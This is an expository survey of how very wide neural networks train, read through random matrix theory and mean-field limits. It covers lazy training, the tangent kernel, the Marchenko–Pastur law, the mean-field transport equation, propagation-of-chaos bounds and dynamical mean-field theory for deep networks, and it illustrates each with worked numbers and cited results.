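# Random matrix theory and mean-field limits as descriptions of how very wide neural networks train

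## Wide networks, gradient descent and the two theories

Random matrix theory and mean-field theory are branches of mathematics that deal with very large systems made of many random parts. Random matrix theory predicts the eigenvalues of large matrices with random entries. Mean-field theory describes many interacting units by the statistics of a typical one. Researchers apply both to neural networks with very wide layers because such a network starts training as a large collection of random numbers, and large random collections often behave predictably.

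### Networks and training

A neural network is a function with many adjustable numbers, called weights. It passes an input, such as the pixel values of an image, through a series of layers. Each layer multiplies its input by a matrix of weights and then applies a nonlinear function φ to every entry of the result. A common choice of φ is ReLU, which turns negative numbers into zero and leaves positive ones unchanged. Each neuron produces one entry of the layer's output. The width N of a layer is its number of neurons. In a convolutional network, which scans an image with small filters, the width is instead the number of channels. The depth of a network is its number of layers.

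Training starts from random weights. A loss function measures how far the network's outputs lie from the wanted ones; a usual choice is half the squared difference, summed over the training examples. Gradient descent computes the derivative of the loss with respect to each weight and moves the weight a small step in the downhill direction:

new weight = old weight − η × (derivative of the loss)

The number η is the learning rate. Going through every example before each step takes a lot of computation, so in practice people use stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which estimates the derivative from a small random batch of examples. The batch size is the number of examples in the batch. Smaller batches give noisier estimates, and one body of theory models that noise with a stochastic differential equation.

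Anyone who builds a wide network must also decide how the size of the initial weights, the scale of the output and the learning rate should change as the width N grows. This rule, called a parametrization, determines what kind of learning the network can do.

### How far each neuron has to move

Take a network with a single hidden layer of N neurons and a single number as output:

f(x) = s · [a₁φ(w₁·x) + a₂φ(w₂·x) + … + a_Nφ(w_N·x)]

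People call this a two-layer network because it has two sets of weights, the vectors wᵢ and the numbers aᵢ. Let the weights start as independent random numbers with mean zero and size about one, and let the input x have fixed dimension and size about one. The two choices of the output scale s that matter are 1/√N and 1/N.

Before training, the N terms in the sum have random signs and largely cancel, so the sum has size √N. The untrained output is therefore about 1 with s = 1/√N. With s = 1/N, it is about 1/√N, which is 0.01 at N = 10,000.

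Gradient descent adds things up differently. The derivative of f with respect to wᵢ is s·aᵢφ′(wᵢ·x)·x. If the output is too low, every neuron steps in whichever direction raises it, so the N small changes share a sign and do not cancel. If each neuron moves a distance δ, the output changes by about s·N·δ. To change the output by 1, each neuron must therefore move

δ = 1/(s·N)

With s = 1/√N, this gives δ = 1/√N, so a weight of size one moves by 1% at N = 10,000 and by 0.1% at N = 1,000,000. With s = 1/N, δ is 1 at every width, so each neuron has to move about as far as its own initial size.

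The learning rate follows from the same sums. One step moves wᵢ by about η·s and so changes the output by about η·s²·N. For the output to change at a rate that does not depend on width, η must be about 1 when s = 1/√N and about N when s = 1/N.

| | Output scale 1/√N | Output scale 1/N |
|---|---|---|
| Output before training | about 1 | about 1/√N |
| Learning rate | about 1 | about N |
| Movement of each neuron | about 1/√N | about 1 |
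| The same at N = 10,000 | 1% | 100% |
| Second-order change in the output | at most about 1/√N | about 1 |

The last row shows why the distance matters. Over a tiny movement any smooth function is nearly a straight line, with an error of about δ² per neuron and hence at most s·N·δ² in total. With s = 1/√N this error vanishes as the network widens, and the network behaves throughout training like its linear approximation around the starting weights. Chizat, Oyallon and Bach (2018) named this behaviour lazy training in *On Lazy Training in Differentiable Programming*. For two-layer networks whose random terms average to zero, they bounded a measure of the departure from linearity by N^(−1/2) + 1/(s·N). A network therefore becomes lazy whenever s·N, the same product as in the movement calculation, grows without limit.

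The outputs of the hidden neurons, φ(wᵢ·x), are the network's features, its internal description of the input. In the lazy regime the features barely change, and training only finds a new way of combining the random initial ones. Feature learning means that the features change by an amount that does not vanish as N grows. Yang and Hu (2020), in *Feature Learning in Infinite-Width Neural Networks*, found that in a two-layer network, after any fixed number of steps, each feature has moved by order 1/√N under the 1/√N scale and by order one under the 1/N scale. For a large family of parametrizations of fully connected networks of any depth, they proved that if training is stable and changes the output, the infinitely wide network either learns features or follows the linear description, but not both. A feature-learning limit also requires the output to be exactly zero before training, which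 fits the table.

Experiments support at least the lazy regime's prediction of how little the weights move. In *Wide Neural Networks of Any Depth Evolve as Linear Models*, Lee, Xiao and colleagues (2019) trained ReLU networks with three hidden layers on 128 handwritten digits for 131,072 steps. The relative change of the input and output weights fell as 1/√N, while that of the matrices between hidden layers fell as 1/N, because both of their dimensions grow with the width. The figure of 1% at N = 10,000 is therefore an order-of-magnitude estimate for the first and last layers, with a constant that depends on the task. Lee and colleagues also found close agreement between networks of practical size, including a wide residual network for images, and their linear approximations.

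When Chizat and colleagues pushed standard convolutional networks into the lazy regime, the networks' accuracy dropped. Yang and Hu showed that pretraining is useless in the lazy limit, because the features never change and a new output layer trained on them gains nothing from the earlier training. In their experiments on word embeddings and on learning from a few examples, the infinitely wide feature-learning network beat both the lazy limit and finite networks. I don't take the good linear fits of Lee and colleagues as evidence that successful networks in general are lazy.

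 Their experiments show that a network can be lazy at practical sizes. They do not show that the best networks are.

Whether a network trains lazily depends on the scale of its output as well as its width. Chizat and colleagues showed that almost any model with zero output at the start, whatever the model's size, becomes lazy if its output is multiplied by a large enough constant. Shrinking the output has the opposite effect. *The Onset of Variance-Limited Behavior for Networks* (2022) gives the scaling argument. If one multiplies the output of a 1/√N network by a factor α and adjusts the learning rate to match, the features move by about 1/(α√N). At N = 10,000, α = 1 gives 1%, α = 0.1 gives 10% and α = 0.01, which makes the overall output factor 1/N, gives 100%. Finite networks therefore pass smoothly from lazy to feature learning as α falls. Karkada (2024), in *The lazy (NTK) and rich (μP)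 regimes*, points out that the transition becomes abrupt only at infinite width, where every intermediate setting that shrinks the relative movement with N counts as lazy.

### The tangent kernel

The linear description has a compact form. When the weights follow small gradient steps, the output on an input x changes at the rate

df(x)/dt = −η · Σ K(x, x′) · (f(x′) − y′)

where the sum runs over the training inputs x′ with targets y′. The function K is the tangent kernel. To compute K(x, x′), one takes the derivatives of f(x) with respect to all the weights, does the same for f(x′), and forms the inner product of the two lists. A large value means that a step which corrects the output on x′ also moves the output on x a good deal.

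For the two-layer network, K(x, x′) equals s² times a sum over neurons of

φ(wᵢ·x)φ(wᵢ·x′) + aᵢ²φ′(wᵢ·x)φ′(wᵢ·x′)(x·x′)

With s = 1/√N, the kernel is an average over N independent neurons, so by the law of large numbers it is nearly deterministic at the start. It then barely changes during training, because no neuron moves by more than about 1/√N. Jacot, Gabriel and Hongler (2018) proved this in *Neural Tangent Kernel* for fully connected networks of any depth with smooth φ. As the widths grow, the kernel converges to a fixed limit that depends only on the depth, φ and the variance of the initial weights, and it keeps that value over any fixed stretch of training.

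A fixed kernel makes training solvable. Evaluating K on all pairs of training inputs gives a matrix, and the error along an eigenvector of that matrix with eigenvalue λ shrinks as exp(−ηλt). With η = 1, by time 5 the error along an eigenvector with λ = 1 has fallen below 1% of its initial value, while the error along one with λ = 0.01 is still at 95%. Under the 1/N scale, ηK also has order one, but the neurons move so far that K changes during training, so the current outputs alone no longer determine how the outputs evolve.

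### The spectrum of a random matrix

Eigenvalues also describe the weight matrices themselves. Let W have N rows and M columns, with M no larger than N, and let its entries be independent random numbers with mean zero and variance σ²/N. The spectrum of W is the set of eigenvalues of WᵀW. These are the squares of the singular values, the factors by which W stretches or shrinks its input along its principal directions. Write q = M/N for the ratio of the two dimensions. As N and M grow with q fixed, the eigenvalues fill an interval with edges

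λ₋ = σ²(1 − √q)² and λ₊ = σ²(1 + √q)²

and their density inside it is

ρ(λ) = √[(λ₊ − λ)(λ − λ₋)] / (2πσ²qλ)

This is the Marchenko–Pastur law. For σ = 1 and q = 1/4, √q is 1/2, so the edges lie at 0.25 and 2.25. A matrix with 10,000 rows and 2,500 columns gives 2,500 eigenvalues spread over that interval. They average 1, but the density peaks at 0.45 and falls gradually towards the upper edge.

One derivation goes through gradient descent. Bordelon (2026), in *Dynamical Mean Field Theory, Random Matrices and Learning in High Dimensions*, considers linear regression on random data, where WᵀW governs the error in the fitted coefficients, and asks what happens on adding one more example and one more coefficient. In a large system the newcomer disturbs everything else only slightly, and the disturbance returns to it as an average. Let G(z) be the average of 1/(z + λ) over all the eigenvalues.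 For σ = 1 the argument yields

G = 1 / (z + 1/(1 + qG))

Multiplying out gives the quadratic qzG² + (z + 1 − q)G − 1 = 0. The density at λ is the imaginary part of G at z = −λ, divided by π, so eigenvalues occur only where the quadratic has complex solutions. That happens where its discriminant, λ² − 2(1 + q)λ + (1 − q)², is negative, which is between (1 − √q)² and (1 + √q)².

The edges determine how quickly the slowest and fastest directions are learned. In linear regression with four random examples per coefficient, these rates are 0.25 and 2.25, a ninefold difference due only to chance.

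The law describes matrices with independent entries, so it fits a weight matrix at the start of training. Gradient descent then adds structured changes, and a change stronger than a threshold known as the BBP transition pushes an eigenvalue out of the interval. Huang and Deng (2026), in *Deep Learning Theory through the Lens of Statistical Physics*, caution against applying the law to other matrices, because the second derivatives of a trained network's loss have heavier-tailed spectra than it predicts.

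### Where the two theories came from

Random matrices entered statistics in 1928, when John Wishart worked out the distribution of correlation matrices computed from Gaussian samples. In the 1950s the physicist Eugene Wigner needed the energy levels of heavy atomic nuclei, which were too complicated to calculate, so he replaced the true energy operator with a large random symmetric matrix. According to *A. Hurwitz and the origins of random matrix theory in mathematics* (2015), Wigner knew of Wishart's work through the statistician Wilks. The eigenvalues of Wigner's matrices follow a semicircle distribution. In 1967 Marchenko and Pastur found the limiting eigenvalue density for Wishart's matrices, now named after them.

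The mean-field side comes from the physics of many interacting bodies. Physicists studying spin glasses, which are magnetic systems whose parts interact with random strengths, developed dynamical mean-field theory. It follows one typical part under the combined influence of the rest. Sompolinsky, Crisanti and Sommers applied it to random recurrent neural networks in 1988, and *Disordered Dynamics in High Dimensions* (Bordelon and Pehlevan, 2026) lists ecology among its later uses. A related line of work treats particles that interact through their overall density. In *Trainability and Accuracy of Neural Networks*, Rotskoff and Vanden-Eijnden (2018) treated the neurons of a two-layer network as the particles and found that the trained network's error falls as 1/N, where N is the number of neurons.

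### What a limit theorem leaves open

A limit theorem guarantees that some quantity approaches a definite value as N grows while other quantities stay fixed or grow at a stated rate. Real networks have large width, large data sets, many layers and long training runs, and the limit can depend on which of these grows first.

The Marchenko–Pastur law shows this for data. If the number of coefficients stays at 2,500 while the number of examples grows, the eigenvalues all converge to 1. At 250,000 examples, q is 0.01 and they lie between 0.81 and 1.21. If both numbers grow with q fixed at 1/4, the eigenvalues remain spread between 0.25 and 2.25, a ninefold range.

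Long training is harder to describe. The theorem of Jacot and colleagues covers a fixed training time, and the dichotomy of Yang and Hu covers a number of steps that does not grow with N. General error bounds often grow exponentially with time. If the bound on the gap between a finite network and its limit is exp(t)/√N, then at N = 10,000 it is useless after t = 4.6, and using a hundred times as many neurons only extends that to t = 6.9. *Propagation of Chaos in One-hidden-layer Neural Networks beyond Logarithmic Time* (2025) tries to address this weakness.

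*Dynamical Decoupling of Generalization and Overfitting in Large Two-Layer Networks* (2025) proves that, from a mean-field start, overfitting (fitting the noise in the training examples) sets in only at times that grow without limit as the network widens. Overfitting therefore never appears if N is taken to infinity first, yet a finite network trained for long enough can overfit. Similarly, Bordelon describes a spin-glass model that never reaches thermal equilibrium in any fixed time if its size goes to infinity first.

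*Width and Depth Limits Commute During Training in Linear Residual Networks* (Zhang and Hayou, 2026) covers the simple case of networks without a nonlinear function, in which each of L layers adds a correction, scaled by 1/√L, to its input. After any fixed number of gradient steps, the output approaches the same value with high probability as width and depth grow, regardless of how they grow relative to each other. But at any fixed width, the average squared output diverges with depth after a single step, because rare initial weights produce enormous updates. Capping the size of each update, a common practice called gradient clipping, removes the divergence, and the typical error at width N is then at most a constant times 1/√N + 1/√L. The constant depends on the number of training steps, so the result does not cover training time that grows along with the network.

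## A two-layer network described as a population of neurons

Under the 1/N output scale, each neuron's weights move a distance of order one during training, so the linear approximation around the starting weights fails. The description can still be simplified, because swapping two neurons leaves the output unchanged. The output therefore depends only on the distribution ρ of the N neurons' weights, and one can follow ρ instead of tracking each neuron.

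### The equation of motion

Write θ = (a, w) for the weights of one neuron and ψ(x; θ) = aφ(w·x) for its contribution. The output f(x) is the average of ψ(x; θ) over ρ. Let the loss be half the squared error averaged over the data, L = ½E[(y − f(x))²]. Expanding the square gives

L = ½E[y²] + (1/N) Σᵢ V(θᵢ) + (1/2N²) Σᵢⱼ U(θᵢ, θⱼ)

with V(θ) = −E[y ψ(x; θ)] and U(θ, θ′) = E[ψ(x; θ) ψ(x; θ′)]. V is low for a neuron whose output matches the target. U is high for two neurons with similar outputs, so it acts as a repulsion between them. The neurons thus resemble a gas of particles that sit in a landscape V and push each other apart.

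Gradient descent with learning rate N and very small steps moves each neuron according to

dθᵢ/dt = −∇Ψ(θᵢ; ρ), where Ψ(θ; ρ) = V(θ) + ∫ U(θ, θ′) ρ(dθ′)

Substituting the definitions gives the potential Ψ(θ; ρ) = −E[(y − f(x)) ψ(x; θ)]. Each neuron therefore moves to increase the correlation between its output and the network's current error, y − f(x). The other neurons affect it only through f.

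To get an equation for ρ, take any smooth function g(θ). Its average over the neurons changes at the rate −∫ ∇g·∇Ψ ρ(dθ). Integrating by parts takes the derivative off g, and because g is arbitrary,

∂ρ/∂t = ∇·(ρ ∇Ψ(θ; ρ))

This is a transport equation. Neurons flow with velocity −∇Ψ, and the number in any region changes only through flow across its boundary. A network of any finite width N solves the equation exactly, with ρ made of N point masses. Width matters only at initialization, when N random neurons approximate a smooth distribution ρ₀. The limit theorems show that the finite network then stays close to the solution that starts from ρ₀.

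Four groups reached this description in the spring of 2018. Mei, Montanari and Nguyen (2018), in *A Mean Field View of the Landscape of Two-Layer Neural Networks*, bounded the distance between SGD and the equation at finite width. Rotskoff and Vanden-Eijnden also derived the fluctuations around the limit, using formal expansions. Chizat and Bach (2018), in *On the Global Convergence of Gradient Descent for Over-parameterized Models*, studied where the flow converges.

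The fourth group treated SGD with one example per step. In *Mean Field Analysis of Neural Networks* (Sirignano and Spiliopoulos, 2018) the learning rate has order one instead of N, so a step moves each neuron by about 1/N and one unit of time takes N steps. The randomness of the individual examples averages out over those steps, so the limit is deterministic. Sirignano and Spiliopoulos trained networks on handwritten digits and found that histograms of the output weights were nearly identical for 10,000, 100,000 and 250,000 neurons.

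Mei and colleagues tested the equation more directly. They trained a network of 800 neurons by SGD to tell apart two Gaussian clouds in 40 dimensions with the same centre but different spreads. Because the problem looks the same from every direction, the equation reduces to one for the length of w alone. Its numerical solution closely matched the lengths in the network.

### A convex loss with restricted motion

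The output is linear in ρ, so mixing two populations half and half gives the average of their outputs. The squared loss is convex in the output, so it is also convex in ρ, and every local minimum over ρ is global.

The same loss is not convex in the weights. Take two ReLU neurons, each with a = 2, scalar inputs, and the target |x|. The weights (w₁, w₂) = (1, −1) fit the target exactly, and so do (−1, 1). At their midpoint, (0, 0), the network outputs zero everywhere. Both solutions have the same ρ, with half the neurons at 1 and half at −1, so there is no bad point between them in terms of ρ.

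Convexity alone does not guarantee that gradient descent succeeds. Mei and colleagues point out that neurons move continuously, so mass cannot disappear from one place and reappear in another. For example, if all neurons start with the same weights, they move together and the network always behaves like a single neuron. The population stops moving when ∇Ψ = 0 wherever there are neurons, but a global minimum also requires Ψ to take its lowest value at those points.

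Mei and colleagues constructed an example in which the final loss depends on the scale of the initial weights. They trained 800 neurons from two different initial scales, using an activation that first falls and then rises. One run ended at a low loss and the other at a high one, and the transport equation predicted both outcomes.

Chizat and Bach found conditions that rule out such failures. Their argument is simplest for ReLU neurons. Doubling both a and w multiplies ψ by four, so along any ray from the origin Ψ is a constant times the squared distance. Where neurons have come to rest, the slope along the ray is zero, so the constant must be zero and Ψ = 0. The population is then optimal unless Ψ is negative in some unoccupied direction. Ψ falls ever more steeply with distance in such a direction, so a neuron there would move outwards and change the output. If the initial neurons cover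 every direction, continuous motion cannot leave that direction empty. The population can therefore settle only at a global minimum.

The theorem has four main assumptions:

- the loss is a smooth convex function of the output;
- the neurons scale as described, either in all their weights or, for bounded activations such as the sigmoid, in the output weight a;
- the initial distribution covers all directions, which no finite network does exactly;
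- the flow converges to something.

The last assumption is the least satisfying, because Chizat and Bach could not derive it under conditions of interest. They also had to rewrite the ReLU network in different variables, because the kink in ReLU makes the usual gradient flow ill-defined. Mei and colleagues proved convergence differently, by adding noise to the equation.

Chizat and Bach's theorem does not give the speed of convergence or the necessary width. In their experiment with a target made of four ReLU neurons in two dimensions, training failed with 5 neurons and succeeded with 10 and with 100. On several synthetic problems, training needed only slightly more neurons than the target had.

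### Neurons that align with one teacher

One small case that can be solved by hand has Gaussian inputs in d dimensions and a single neuron as its target, y = φ(u·x), where the unit vector u is called the teacher direction. All output weights are fixed at a = 1, every w is kept at length one, and φ(z) = (z² − 1)/√2. For this φ, the average of φ(w·x)φ(w′·x) over the inputs is (w·w′)².

Let v = w·u be a neuron's overlap with the teacher. Then V = −v². If every neuron has the same squared overlap p = v², and the rest of each w points in a random direction, the average of (w·w′)² over the other neurons is pv², up to a correction of order 1/d. The potential is therefore

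Ψ = −(1 − p)v²

Each neuron slides towards u or −u, which are equivalent because φ is even. The pull weakens by the factor 1 − p as the others align, because they have already removed part of the error. Moving down this potential on the sphere gives

dp/dt = 4p(1 − p)², with loss L = ½(1 − p)²

A random direction in d dimensions has p of about 1/d, so the neurons start near p = 0, where the speed is almost zero. With d = 1,000, p reaches 0.5 at t = 2.0, 0.9 at t = 4.5 and 0.99 at t = 27.6. Multiplying d by 1,000 adds only ln(1,000)/4 = 1.7 to each of these times. This slow start is called the burn-in, and its length grows as log d.

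Training is also slow near the end. When p is close to 1, 1 − p falls as 1/(4t), so the loss falls as 1/(32t²). With a realistic spread of initial overlaps, the late loss is about 1/(8t²), the same power of t.

*A Dynamical Theory of Overfitting and Generalization in Large Two-Layer Networks* (Montanari and Urbani, 2025) gives the corresponding equations for when the output weights are also trained. If the target and network share an activation, a = v = 1 is the only fixed point with positive v. If that activation also has a linear part, the neurons reach this point without an initial delay that grows with d.

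### How wide the network must be

The neurons of a finite network start out independent, but training makes them interact. Propagation of chaos ("chaos" is an old term for independence) is the claim that the resulting dependence vanishes as N grows. For any fixed number k of neurons, their joint distribution at time t approaches that of k independent draws from ρ at time t. Sirignano and Spiliopoulos proved this for any fixed training time. It is plausible because the neurons interact through the network's output, and each neuron contributes only 1/N of that output.

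Rotskoff and Vanden-Eijnden estimated that the output differs from its limit by about 1/√N at any fixed time. For trained networks they found an error of 1/N, but only under certain conditions and after times much longer than log N.

A proof for a definite width usually compares two sets of neurons. The real neurons interact with each other. Each has a shadow that starts at the same place but moves in the potential of the infinitely wide network, so the shadows stay independent. Let Δ be the largest distance between a neuron and its shadow. Two things make Δ grow. An existing gap changes the velocity by at most c·Δ, where c measures how sharply velocities vary, and replacing ρ by N samples adds an error of about b/√N. So

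dΔ/dt ≤ cΔ + b/√N, and hence Δ(t) ≤ (b/c√N)(exp(ct) − 1)

The second step applies Grönwall's inequality, which gives an exponential because the proof allows every gap to grow at the worst possible rate at every moment. The following shows what the bound would require in the teacher example with d = 1,000, if Δ must stay below 0.1 and b = c = 1. These constants are generous to the bound, since gaps near the start of the example already grow at rate 2.

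| Squared overlap p | Loss | Time | Width that the bound requires |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.125 | 2.0 | 3,900 |
| 0.9 | 0.005 | 4.5 | 830,000 |
| 0.99 | 0.00005 | 27.6 | 10²⁶ |

The bound of Mei and colleagues has the same exponential factor. They did not expect to remove it in general, because their assumptions allow unstable dynamics. For a burn-in of length log d, this factor is a power of d, which is tolerable. But some targets need a burn-in whose length is itself a power of d, and the bound then requires a width exponential in d.

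The teacher example also shows why the bound is too pessimistic. Near the start the overlap obeys dv/dt ≈ 2v, so a small error in v grows in proportion to v. As a neuron's overlap rises from 1/√d to near 1, its early error grows by a factor of at most about √d, however long the rise takes. For a steeper law such as dv/dt = v³ the factor is d^(3/2), which is still a power of d, although the rise now takes a time of order d.

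*Propagation of Chaos in One-hidden-layer Neural Networks beyond Logarithmic Time*, from April 2025, turns this idea into a proof. Neurons leave the flat region at different times, so one neuron can pass its magnified error to another that has yet to leave. If this happens often enough, it could restore exponential growth. The proof therefore assumes that, on average, neurons far from the teachers respond only weakly to a disturbance in any one neuron, by at most about 1/T over a training time T. It also assumes that the potential curves upwards around each teacher neuron, and that the teachers are finite in number and symmetrically arranged. Under these assumptions, the width needs to grow only as a power of d and T.

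The paper verifies these conditions for a single teacher whose activation has no component below degree k, with k at least 4. Learning then takes a time of order d^((k−2)/2). The theorem requires at least d^(13k) neurons, which is 10⁵² for k = 4 and d = 10. This improves on exponential growth, but the required width is still far too large for a real network.

Another approach uses the fact that the loss itself goes to zero. The rate at which a neuron's own gap can grow is the curvature of Ψ at its position, and Ψ is proportional to the remaining error y − f(x). Glasgow and Bruna (2026), in *Uniform-in-Time Weak Propagation-of-Chaos in Shallow Neural Networks*, use this to replace the constant c by C√L, where L is now the loss of the infinitely wide network above its minimum. The interaction between neurons only damps the gaps, so the total magnification is at most

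exp(C ∫ √L dt)

If L falls faster than t⁻², the integral is finite and the magnification stays bounded for all time. Sampling errors still accumulate, and neurons can drift far from their shadows in directions that hardly affect the output. Glasgow and Bruna therefore compare outputs instead of positions, which is what "weak" means in their title. They bound the difference up to a time of about N^(1/6). By then both networks have a small loss, and gradient flow never raises the loss, so both outputs stay near the target and therefore near each other.

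This explains the rate in their theorem. If L falls as t⁻ᶜ with c above 2, the squared difference between the outputs is at most of order N^(−c/6) at all times, and this bound improves with c until it reaches 1/N at c = 6. At c = 3, using a hundred times as many neurons reduces the bound tenfold. The teacher example has c = 2, where the integral grows as log t. Glasgow and Bruna cover this borderline case with a weaker bound on the squared difference, one that falls no faster than N^(−1/8).

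The result requires strong assumptions. The activation must be smooth, the network must be able to represent the target exactly, and the main theorem covers training only the first-layer weights. The length of the burn-in appears in an exponent, so the theorem suits burn-ins of order log d but not those that grow as a power of d, as in the 2025 paper. The decay rate is also an assumption. Glasgow and Bruna checked it numerically on synthetic problems and found it fast enough in many settings where the target's neuron distribution was smooth.

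These theorems do not explain why networks of 800 neurons already follow the equation closely in the experiments of Mei and colleagues. The widths in the proofs are sufficient but probably far larger than necessary.

### Learning first, overfitting much later

So far the loss has mostly been an average over unlimited data. With n noisy examples, the network can also lower its training loss by fitting the noise. Montanari and Urbani studied when this happens for a target that depends on one direction of the input. They let n, d and N grow while keeping n/(Nd), the number of examples per first-layer weight, fixed.

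A classical bound on the capacity of such networks implies that, to fit noise, the output weights aᵢ must have an average size of at least a constant times √(n/d), which is proportional to √N when the ratio n/(Nd) is fixed. The aᵢ have order one at a mean-field initialization, so at N = 10,000 gradient descent must enlarge them roughly a hundredfold before the network can fit the noise completely.

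Using dynamical mean-field theory, which the next section introduces, Montanari and Urbani predict three stages:

- At times of order one the neurons align with the target direction, and training and test errors fall together. The transport equation describes this stage.
- Between times of order one and order N, the training error creeps down, the output weights slowly grow, and the test error stays roughly constant.
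- At times of order N the output weights reach order √N and the training error goes to zero. The overlap with the target direction falls to about 1/√N, and the test error rises to that of a method with a fixed kernel.

They call the last change feature unlearning. In simulations with d = 200, networks trained by SGD followed the predicted curves for the output weights and both errors.

Only part of this picture has been proved. Montanari and Urbani proved that the output weights grow at most linearly in time, and that the gap between test and training error stays small up to times well below (n/d)^(1/4), or N^(1/4) at a fixed ratio. At N = 10,000 that is a time of order 10, while the predicted delay is 10,000. They also proved that the mean-field equations track the network up to times of order (log N)^(1/3) when n/d is at least as large as N. The evidence for the much longer delay comes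 from the approximate calculation and the simulations.

The result depends on the size of the initial output weights. If they are of order √N, equivalent to the lazy 1/√N scaling, the network learns only the best linear approximation to the target, within a time of order 1/N. The neurons then move a long way, but orthogonally to the target direction, so the test error does not improve. If the initial output weights are large enough, the network fits the noise at times of order one.

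## Deep networks described by one typical neuron per layer

The transport equation works for two-layer networks because each neuron's position is given by its weights (a, w), which no other neuron shares. Between two hidden layers, the weights form an N × N matrix W, and each entry is shared by a neuron in the lower layer and one in the upper layer. Each neuron in the upper layer has N incoming weights, so its position gains dimensions as the network widens.

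Yang and Hu point out that shrinking the initial variance of the hidden weights to 1/N² leaves a deep network stuck at its initial function. Hidden weights usually start with variance 1/N instead, which makes the input to each neuron a sum of N random terms of size 1/√N, and this sum is of order one and nearly Gaussian. The theory therefore has to describe how a large random matrix changes during training.

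### The same matrix forwards and backwards

Gradient descent needs the derivative of the output with respect to every neuron. Backpropagation computes these derivatives layer by layer, starting from the output. Where the forward pass multiplies a layer's activations by W, the backward pass multiplies the derivatives in the layer above by Wᵀ.

Take a fixed vector c with N entries, and define the overlap of another vector b with c as b·c/|c|². Each of the N entries of Wc is a random number with variance |c|²/N, so |Wc|² is close to |c|², and

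c·(WᵀWc) = |Wc|² ≈ |c|²

The overlap of WᵀWc with c is therefore 1. If Wᵀ is replaced by the transpose of an independent matrix W̃, the overlap becomes (W̃c)·(Wc), whose N terms have random signs and cancel, giving 0. With Gaussian entries and N = 10,000, the two overlaps are 1 ± 0.014 and 0 ± 0.01. Each entry of WᵀWc is the corresponding entry of c plus noise of about the same size, while the entries of W̃ᵀWc are only noise.

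The backward pass reuses the forward pass's weights, which affects learning after a single step. Consider a linear network with h₁ = Ux, h₂ = Wh₁ and output f = a·h₂/N, where x has length one and the entries of a have size one. The derivative of f with respect to h₁ is Wᵀa/N, so a gradient step on U alone moves h₁ by εWᵀa, where ε depends on the learning rate and the error. On the next forward pass, h₂ moves by εWWᵀa, which is εa plus noise, and the output moves by ε. If the backward pass had used an independent matrix instead of W, h₁ would have moved just as far, but the output would not have changed.

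The same calculation works with a nonlinear φ. Let g_k be the backward signal at neuron k of the upper layer, and let r_j = Σ W_kj g_k be the signal that reaches neuron j of the lower layer. After a training step the activation φ(h_j) depends on r_j, and through r_j on the single weight W_ij. For a Gaussian weight with variance 1/N, integration by parts gives

average of W_ij φ(h_j) = (1/N) × average of ∂φ(h_j)/∂W_ij = (g_i/N) × average of ∂φ(h_j)/∂r_j

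Summing over the N neurons j gives the input to neuron i:

(Wφ(h))_i = Gaussian term + R·g_i

R, called the response, is the average of ∂φ(h_j)/∂r_j over the lower layer. In the linear example, R = ε. Each neuron's input therefore depends on its own earlier backward signal, which is why the limiting equations have memory.

Before training, backward signals cannot have affected the forward signals, because the first forward pass happens before any backward signal exists. *Feature Learning Dynamics in Infinite-Depth Neural Networks* (Yao, Wu and Gao, 2025) shows that, for a class of residual networks of width N at initialization, using independent weights in the backward pass changes each backward signal by a mean squared distance of at most order 1/N, regardless of depth. After one step of SGD, the difference no longer vanishes as N grows.

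### The equations for a typical neuron

Dynamical mean-field theory (DMFT) turns this into a closed description of training. Bordelon and Pehlevan (2022), in *Self-Consistent Dynamical Field Theory of Kernel Evolution in Wide Neural Networks*, derived it for networks with L hidden layers and output f = a·φ(h_L)/(γ₀N). Here γ₀ sets how far the features move. It equals 1/(α√N), where α is the output factor used earlier, so γ₀ → 0 gives the lazy regime.

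The theory follows two quantities for one typical neuron in each layer. The forward field h_ℓ(t) is the neuron's input at training time t. The backward field z_ℓ(t) is the signal that arrives from the layer above, and g_ℓ = φ′(h_ℓ)z_ℓ is the signal that the neuron passes down. For a single training example with error Δ = y − f,

h_ℓ(t) = u_ℓ(t) + ∫₀ᵗ [R_ℓ₋₁(t,s) + γ₀Δ(s)Φ_ℓ₋₁(t,s)] g_ℓ(s) ds

z_ℓ(t) = r_ℓ(t) + ∫₀ᵗ [S_ℓ₊₁(t,s) + γ₀Δ(s)G_ℓ₊₁(t,s)] φ(h_ℓ(s)) ds

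With several examples, each integral also sums over them. The pieces are as follows.

- **Gaussian part.** u_ℓ and r_ℓ are independent Gaussian random functions of time. They come from the initial weights acting on the changing activations and backward signals.
- **Correlation functions.** Φ_ℓ(t,s) is the average of φ(h_ℓ(t))φ(h_ℓ(s)) over the neurons of layer ℓ, and G_ℓ(t,s) is the average of g_ℓ(t)g_ℓ(s). Φ_ℓ₋₁ is the covariance of u_ℓ, and G_ℓ₊₁ is the covariance of r_ℓ.
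- **Learned part.** The terms with Δ come from the weight updates. Each update adds a multiple of g φ(h)ᵀ to a weight matrix, and multiplying that by the current activations produces Φ.
- **Response part.** R_ℓ(t,s) is the average of ∂φ(h_ℓ(t))/∂r_ℓ(s), and S_ℓ(t,s) is the average of ∂g_ℓ(t)/∂u_ℓ(s). Both describe the echo from using W twice.

The tangent kernel K is the sum over layers of G_ℓ₊₁(t,t)Φ_ℓ(t,t), and the output changes at the rate KΔ. With several examples, Φ and K are also indexed by pairs of examples. Φ is then the feature kernel, which gives the similarity between the network's internal representations of each pair of inputs.

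In a two-layer network both response functions are zero, because it has no random matrix between hidden layers. The equations then describe a particle moving down the potential Ψ of the previous section. When γ₀ = 0, the learned part also disappears, h_ℓ and z_ℓ remain Gaussian, and the kernel stays fixed.

Bordelon and Pehlevan derived the equations above by averaging over all initial weights. The correlation and response functions of a width-N network then have a probability proportional to exp(N·S), where S is a function of them that does not depend on N and is unrelated to the response function S_ℓ. As N grows, the probability concentrates where S is stationary, and the stationarity conditions are these equations. They say that this derivation is not fully rigorous.

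Yang and Hu had already derived the same limit rigorously, using a method called Tensor Programs. The whole training run is written as a sequence of matrix multiplications and entrywise functions, and a theorem then gives the distribution of each vector's entries in turn. The theorem shows that at any fixed step, a layer's activations are roughly independent draws from one distribution. For γ₀ = 1 and discrete steps, Bordelon and Pehlevan's process is the same as the one Yang and Hu found under µP, the parametrization that extends the 1/N output scale to deep networks.

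### Solving the equations

The correlation functions determine the fields, and averages over the fields determine the correlation functions. Bordelon and Pehlevan solve this loop by repeated guessing:

1. Guess Φ, G, R and S for every layer.
2. Compute the tangent kernel from Φ and G, and solve for the output and the error over the whole training run.
3. For each layer, draw many pairs of Gaussian functions u and r, and solve for h and z along each pair.
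4. Average over these samples to get new values of Φ, G, R and S.
5. Mix the new values with the old ones, and go back to step 2 until nothing changes.

For three hidden layers the loop settles in about 15 rounds.

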